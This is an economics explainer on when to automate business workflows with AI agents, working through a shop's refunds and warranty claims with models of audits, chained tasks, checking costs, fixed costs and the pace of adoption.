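Once the shop has sorted its refunds, its employees see only the hard ones. The weekly random audit then becomes the shop's main way of learning about the rest, since a customer who receives too much money may never complain.

How often the agent gets worse determines whether that audit needs to cover 100 refunds. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 easy refunds a week on its own, and its failure rate jumps from 1% to 5%. Each refund then costs $3.20 more on average than it would with a good reviewer, or $6,400 a week.

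| Weekly audit | Reviewer returns after | Chance of noticing each week | Average loss before noticing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 refunds | 3 failures | 46% | $13,900 | Fewer than one a year |
| 100 refunds | 4 failures | 74% | $8,600 | About one a year |

At $4 each, the extra 50 audits a week cost $10,400 a year and save about $5,300 each time the agent gets worse, so they break even if that happens about twice a year. A careful audit would cost more than $4, but an error that spread before anyone noticed would also cost more.

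*Soei* (2026) proposes a ladder of autonomy for coding agents that includes such audits. At the lower levels, a person approves the agent's edits or reviews the claims it couldn't verify. At higher levels, the person audits only a sample. An agent earns each level separately for each type of task. It loses that level automatically if its results in real use or on repeated tests fall below a set standard, which might happen after a model upgrade. Under a rule like this, the shop could put gift-card refunds back under review while the agent kept handling ordinary refunds alone.

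## How reliability decides which parts of a workflow are automated

After refunding forty cracked kettles, the shop will want its money back from the manufacturer. Claiming it takes five stages: collecting the complaints, matching them to purchase orders, working out which ones the warranty covers, adding up the amount and drafting the claim. An agent could do any of these stages, though each might take it many steps. The break-even success rates so far are for single tasks, but in a chain of stages, the value of automating one also depends on how well the others go.

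### Kremer's O-ring model

The standard economic model of such chains comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. It takes its name from the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of a task is the share of the product's full value that survives it, on average. A quality of 95% could mean that a worker ruins one product in 20, or takes 5% off the value of every product. Mistakes are independent, so for a given amount of capital

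expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where q₁ to qₙ are the qualities of the tasks. The power law for an agent's steps is a special case of this formula.

Suppose a perfect claim is worth $100 to the shop and four of the five stages have a quality of 98%. In the next table, the quality of the fifth stage varies.

| Quality of the fifth stage | Expected value of the claim | Gain from perfecting one of the other stages |
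|---|---|---|
| 98% | $90.39 | $1.84 |
| 80% | $73.79 | $1.51 |
| 50% | $46.12 | $0.94 |
| 10% | $9.22 | $0.19 |

If the fifth stage ruins half the claims, half the gain from improving any other stage is lost. The shop should work on the weak stage first, because raising its quality from 50% to 60% adds $9.22, about ten times as much as perfecting one of the others.

Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. Agents can partly get around this limit by retrying, but only if something can recognise a correct result, so checking is often the weak stage in a chain of agents.

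Software development shows a similar pattern. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Autonomous agents raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Some of the extra commits may have been smaller, but it is plausible that, as the researchers argue, agents speed up the writing of code much more than the review, testing and coordination that turn it into a product.

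### What happens to the remaining human work

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by Alex Imas and a co-author, sets out the arithmetic. If the worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks and produces quality *a* per hour, output before automation is (ah/n)^n. If machines of quality θ take over *k* tasks, output becomes

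θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

If a machine takes over one of a worker's five tasks, the worker can spend 25% more time on each of the other four and does each 25% better. These four improvements multiply output by 1.25^4, or 2.44. The machine could therefore do its task at 41% of the worker's former quality without reducing output.

That result depends on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit. An employee who already gets each stage right 98% of the time has little room to improve. Even if the extra time made the other four stages perfect, the agent would have to get its own stage right at least 90.4% of the time to match the employee doing all five alone.

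Gans and Goldfarb predict that partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. Their model has no separate role for checking, but a check can be one of the worker's tasks. The person who checks the claim then becomes more important as agents take over the other stages, until the company can automate the whole job. In their essay, Imas and a co-author give the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The investment is much more attractive if that task is the last one a person still does, because the company then no longer has to pay anyone for the job.

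### One check for several stages

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model checking directly. A company can have a person do each step of a workflow, have AI do it and a person check the result, or let AI do several consecutive steps with one check at the end. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is

time to check the last step ÷ product of the steps' success rates

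The model assumes that steps fail independently, that the final check finds every error, and that another AI attempt requires only the time to prompt and check it.

If each of five stages succeeds 98% of the time, all five succeed 90.4% of the time. The following comparison for the shop's claim uses less generous assumptions. Each stage costs $1 to run, and a check costs $4 and catches four out of five errors. The agent redoes whatever the check rejects, and sending out a wrong claim costs $200.

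| Arrangement | Runs and checks | Wrong claims sent | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check after each stage | $25.41 | 2.0% | $29.44 |
| One check at the end | $9.75 | 2.1% | $13.91 |
| No check | $5.00 | 9.6% | $24.22 |

Five checks let through almost as many wrong claims as one, because either way each error is checked only once. Later checks might also catch earlier errors, but even if five checks caught every error, they would cost $25.51. Checking a whole claim may take longer than checking one stage, but in this example a final check is cheaper than no check as long as it costs less than about $13.50.

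Checking every stage makes sense when the work is expensive to redo. Here it is cheaper than a single final check if each stage costs more than about $47 to run, though checking every few stages may be better still.

With the original $1 stages, a single final check is the cheapest of the three arrangements when each stage is between about 83% and 99.5% reliable. As reliability rises, the intermediate checks stop being worthwhile long before the final check does, so a company may be right to stop checking an agent's intermediate work but still need someone to read the result.

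Chaining can also give AI a step that a person would do better. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, a person needs six minutes for the middle of three steps, while AI gets it right only 30% of the time. Choosing the best method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes of human time. A chain of all three takes 15.6, mainly because nobody has to do or check the first step, which takes 25 minutes either way. (The model's time units are read here as minutes.)

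But this chain succeeds on only about one attempt in four, so the result relies heavily on a final check that finds every error. If the shop's agent misreads the warranty at the third stage, the finished claim may still look reasonable. To catch the mistake, the shop would need either a check at that stage or a final check that compares the claim with the warranty.

The order of the steps also affects which ones are automated. Demirer and colleagues compare workflows made of the same four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. When easy and hard steps alternate, the company does everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. When the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

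Actual AI use fits this prediction. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Claude with lists of the tasks in different occupations and business processes. AI did consecutive steps more often than would be expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given step if it also did the neighbouring ones. A language model ordered the occupational tasks, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had ordered. The pattern could have other causes, such as some departments having better data or keener managers than others.

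### When checking costs too much

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that human checks can also disappear from work that agents do badly. Catalini, Hui and Wu, the economists who wrote it, assume that companies use an agent for a task when this costs less than a person's wage. Checking is affordable only if it costs less than a budget *B*, the most that a company will pay for it. The cost of checking is

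wage × time until an error becomes apparent ÷ checker's experience

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to become apparent. An experienced checker can judge the result sooner but may charge more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
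|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper than a person | An agent does the work and a person checks it | An agent does the work unchecked |
| Agent is more expensive than a person | A person does work that others can verify | A person does work that others cannot verify affordably |

Cheaper computing moves tasks into the upper row, but it doesn't make human checkers more experienced, so more and more work ends up in the upper right cell.

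The number of experienced reviewers may even fall. People learn to judge refunds by handling them, so a shop that gives all its routine refunds to an agent also stops training future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues suggest training people through deliberate practice on simulated cases instead. They warn against replacing human reviewers with AI because it may make the same errors as the agent.

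The model takes the budget *B* as given. For the shop, a check is worth at most the loss it prevents, which is $7.20 per refund when the agent succeeds 95% of the time and $1.44 at 99%. A $4 check is therefore worth keeping only in the first case. Errors may remain rare if a company drops a check because the agent has improved, but if it drops one because reviewers have become too expensive, errors that used to be caught will start to take effect. The company can tell which has happened only by measuring the agent's success rate.

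### Spreading the fixed costs

Even a reliable agent can lose money if there is too little work for it. A company has to pay to build, test and maintain the agent however many tasks it handles. Automation pays only if

(building cost ÷ years of use + yearly testing and maintenance) ÷ tasks per year < saving per task

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of how much this matters for computer vision, which includes work such as inspecting products or reading medical images. In its example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, and checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

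If a company had to pay $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, plus the costs of data and computing, automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the pay that goes to vision tasks in US businesses outside farming. With free data and computing and a small engineering team, the share would rise to 49%. Many tasks would still be too small or too scattered among companies to justify even that smaller expense.

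As a rough estimate from the same figures, a reviewed agent with a 95% success rate saves the shop $16.20 per refund compared with an employee. Spread over five years, ignoring interest, the full engineering costs are about $596,000 a year, so the shop would need about 36,800 refunds a year to break even. The bare-bones version, which costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, would need about 9,600.

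The most important change since 2024 is that a company can often start with a general-purpose model instead of training its own, so many customers share the fixed costs of development. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find that this greatly increases the amount of vision work worth automating. For companies acting alone, they estimate that work accounting for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The earlier estimate was 23%, but it came from a different estimation model, so the lower figure does not show that automation became less attractive.

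Li and colleagues also find that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a company may do best to buy a fairly accurate system and keep people for the remaining work, even in the long run. This may be less true of a rented model whose developer keeps improving it for everyone. The shop then gets the better model without paying for its development, but still has to connect it to the payment system and test it on the shop's own refunds.

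If the shop drops the reviewer, it has to audit the agent instead, which adds a fixed cost. At a success rate of 99%, dropping the review saves $2.56 per refund. Auditing 100 refunds a week at $4 each costs $20,800 a year, so the shop needs about 8,100 refunds a year to cover the audit. A smaller shop could reasonably keep reviewing an agent that a larger one would run unsupervised.

### Why adoption can jump

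The cheapest way to organise work may change abruptly even when AI success rates improve smoothly. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps, one much harder for AI than the other. They measure AI quality by its chance of success on the easy step. Below 0.5, the cheapest option is for a person to do both steps. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above about 0.92, AI does both steps with one check.

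Improving quality from 0.90 to 0.91 saves only 0.05 minutes of human time. After the switch, improving it from 0.93 to 0.94 saves 1.15 minutes, more than 20 times as much, because the improvement also applies to the hard step. A manager who judged the technology by the earlier gains would badly underestimate the later ones.

Gans and Goldfarb also predict jumps, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a company may adopt several tools together. Trammell gives another reason in *Workflows and Automation*, which assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group may then barely raise output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Once AI can do the whole group, workers no longer need that practice.

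A long period of rising productivity is therefore weak evidence that a worker's job in such a workflow is safe. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay by Imas and a co-author. A company may see little reason to automate a job until outside developers have automated 19 of its 20 tasks, and then pay to automate the last one.

### Why change can still be gradual

A workflow can be automated gradually even if each kind of work in it has a sharp threshold. Suppose the shop has five equally common kinds of refund, on which the agent fails 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of the time. The shop can stop reviewing a kind of refund when the agent's failure rate on it is below 2.8%, and each new model halves every failure rate.

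| Model | Refunds unreviewed if the shop uses one average | Refunds unreviewed if it decides by kind |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0% | 40% |
| Next | 0% | 60% |
| Second | 100% | 80% |
| Third | 100% | 100% |

A shop that looks only at the average goes from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing. With the second model, it also stops reviewing the hardest kind of task too early, while that kind still fails 4% of the time. A shop that decides separately for each kind of task changes gradually and avoids that mistake. Across an economy, adoption is more gradual still, even if each company switches all at once, because companies differ in their volumes, wages and error costs.

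Svanberg and colleagues found a similar spread in vision work. The value of automating a task varied so much that the cost of a system had to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise steadily. According to MIT IDE, their co-author Neil Thompson said that even with costs falling 20% a year, automating vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes an expected burst of automation where it already pays, followed by a slower phase. Thompson's forecast now looks too long for work that a general-purpose agent can do, because a company no longer needs a separate system for each task, although tasks still differ in volume and error cost.

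Reorganising work also takes time. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a hospital where AI takes over classifying images from radiologists. The hospital has to decide whether the same doctors should advise colleagues and monitor the AI, or whether monitoring should be a separate job. Demirer and colleagues point out that dividing work among more people reduces the skills each person needs but adds time for handing work over. Better AI changes both, so their model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

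A working machine can exist for decades before the system around it is ready to use it everywhere. Telephone exchanges are an extreme case. Automatic switchboards date from the 1880s, but the number of human operators kept growing until the 1930s, when there were about 180,000 (Rinehart, 2024, *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*). The last hand-operated switchboard in the United States closed in 1991. This century-long delay is a poor forecast for agents, because software spreads much faster than equipment that a company has to install town by town.

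Liability can keep human checks in place for longer. At a success rate of 95%, the shop's $4 check is worth $7.20 if the shop pays the full $200 for each error, but only $3.20 if it pays $100. A shop that paid only half would drop the check too soon, and a law that made it pay the full amount would reverse that decision. Clear liability rules could also speed up adoption elsewhere, because a company that knows what it would owe can insure against it. Insurers will probably want records of past losses before they offer a good price, and those records will take years to build up for rare, expensive errors.
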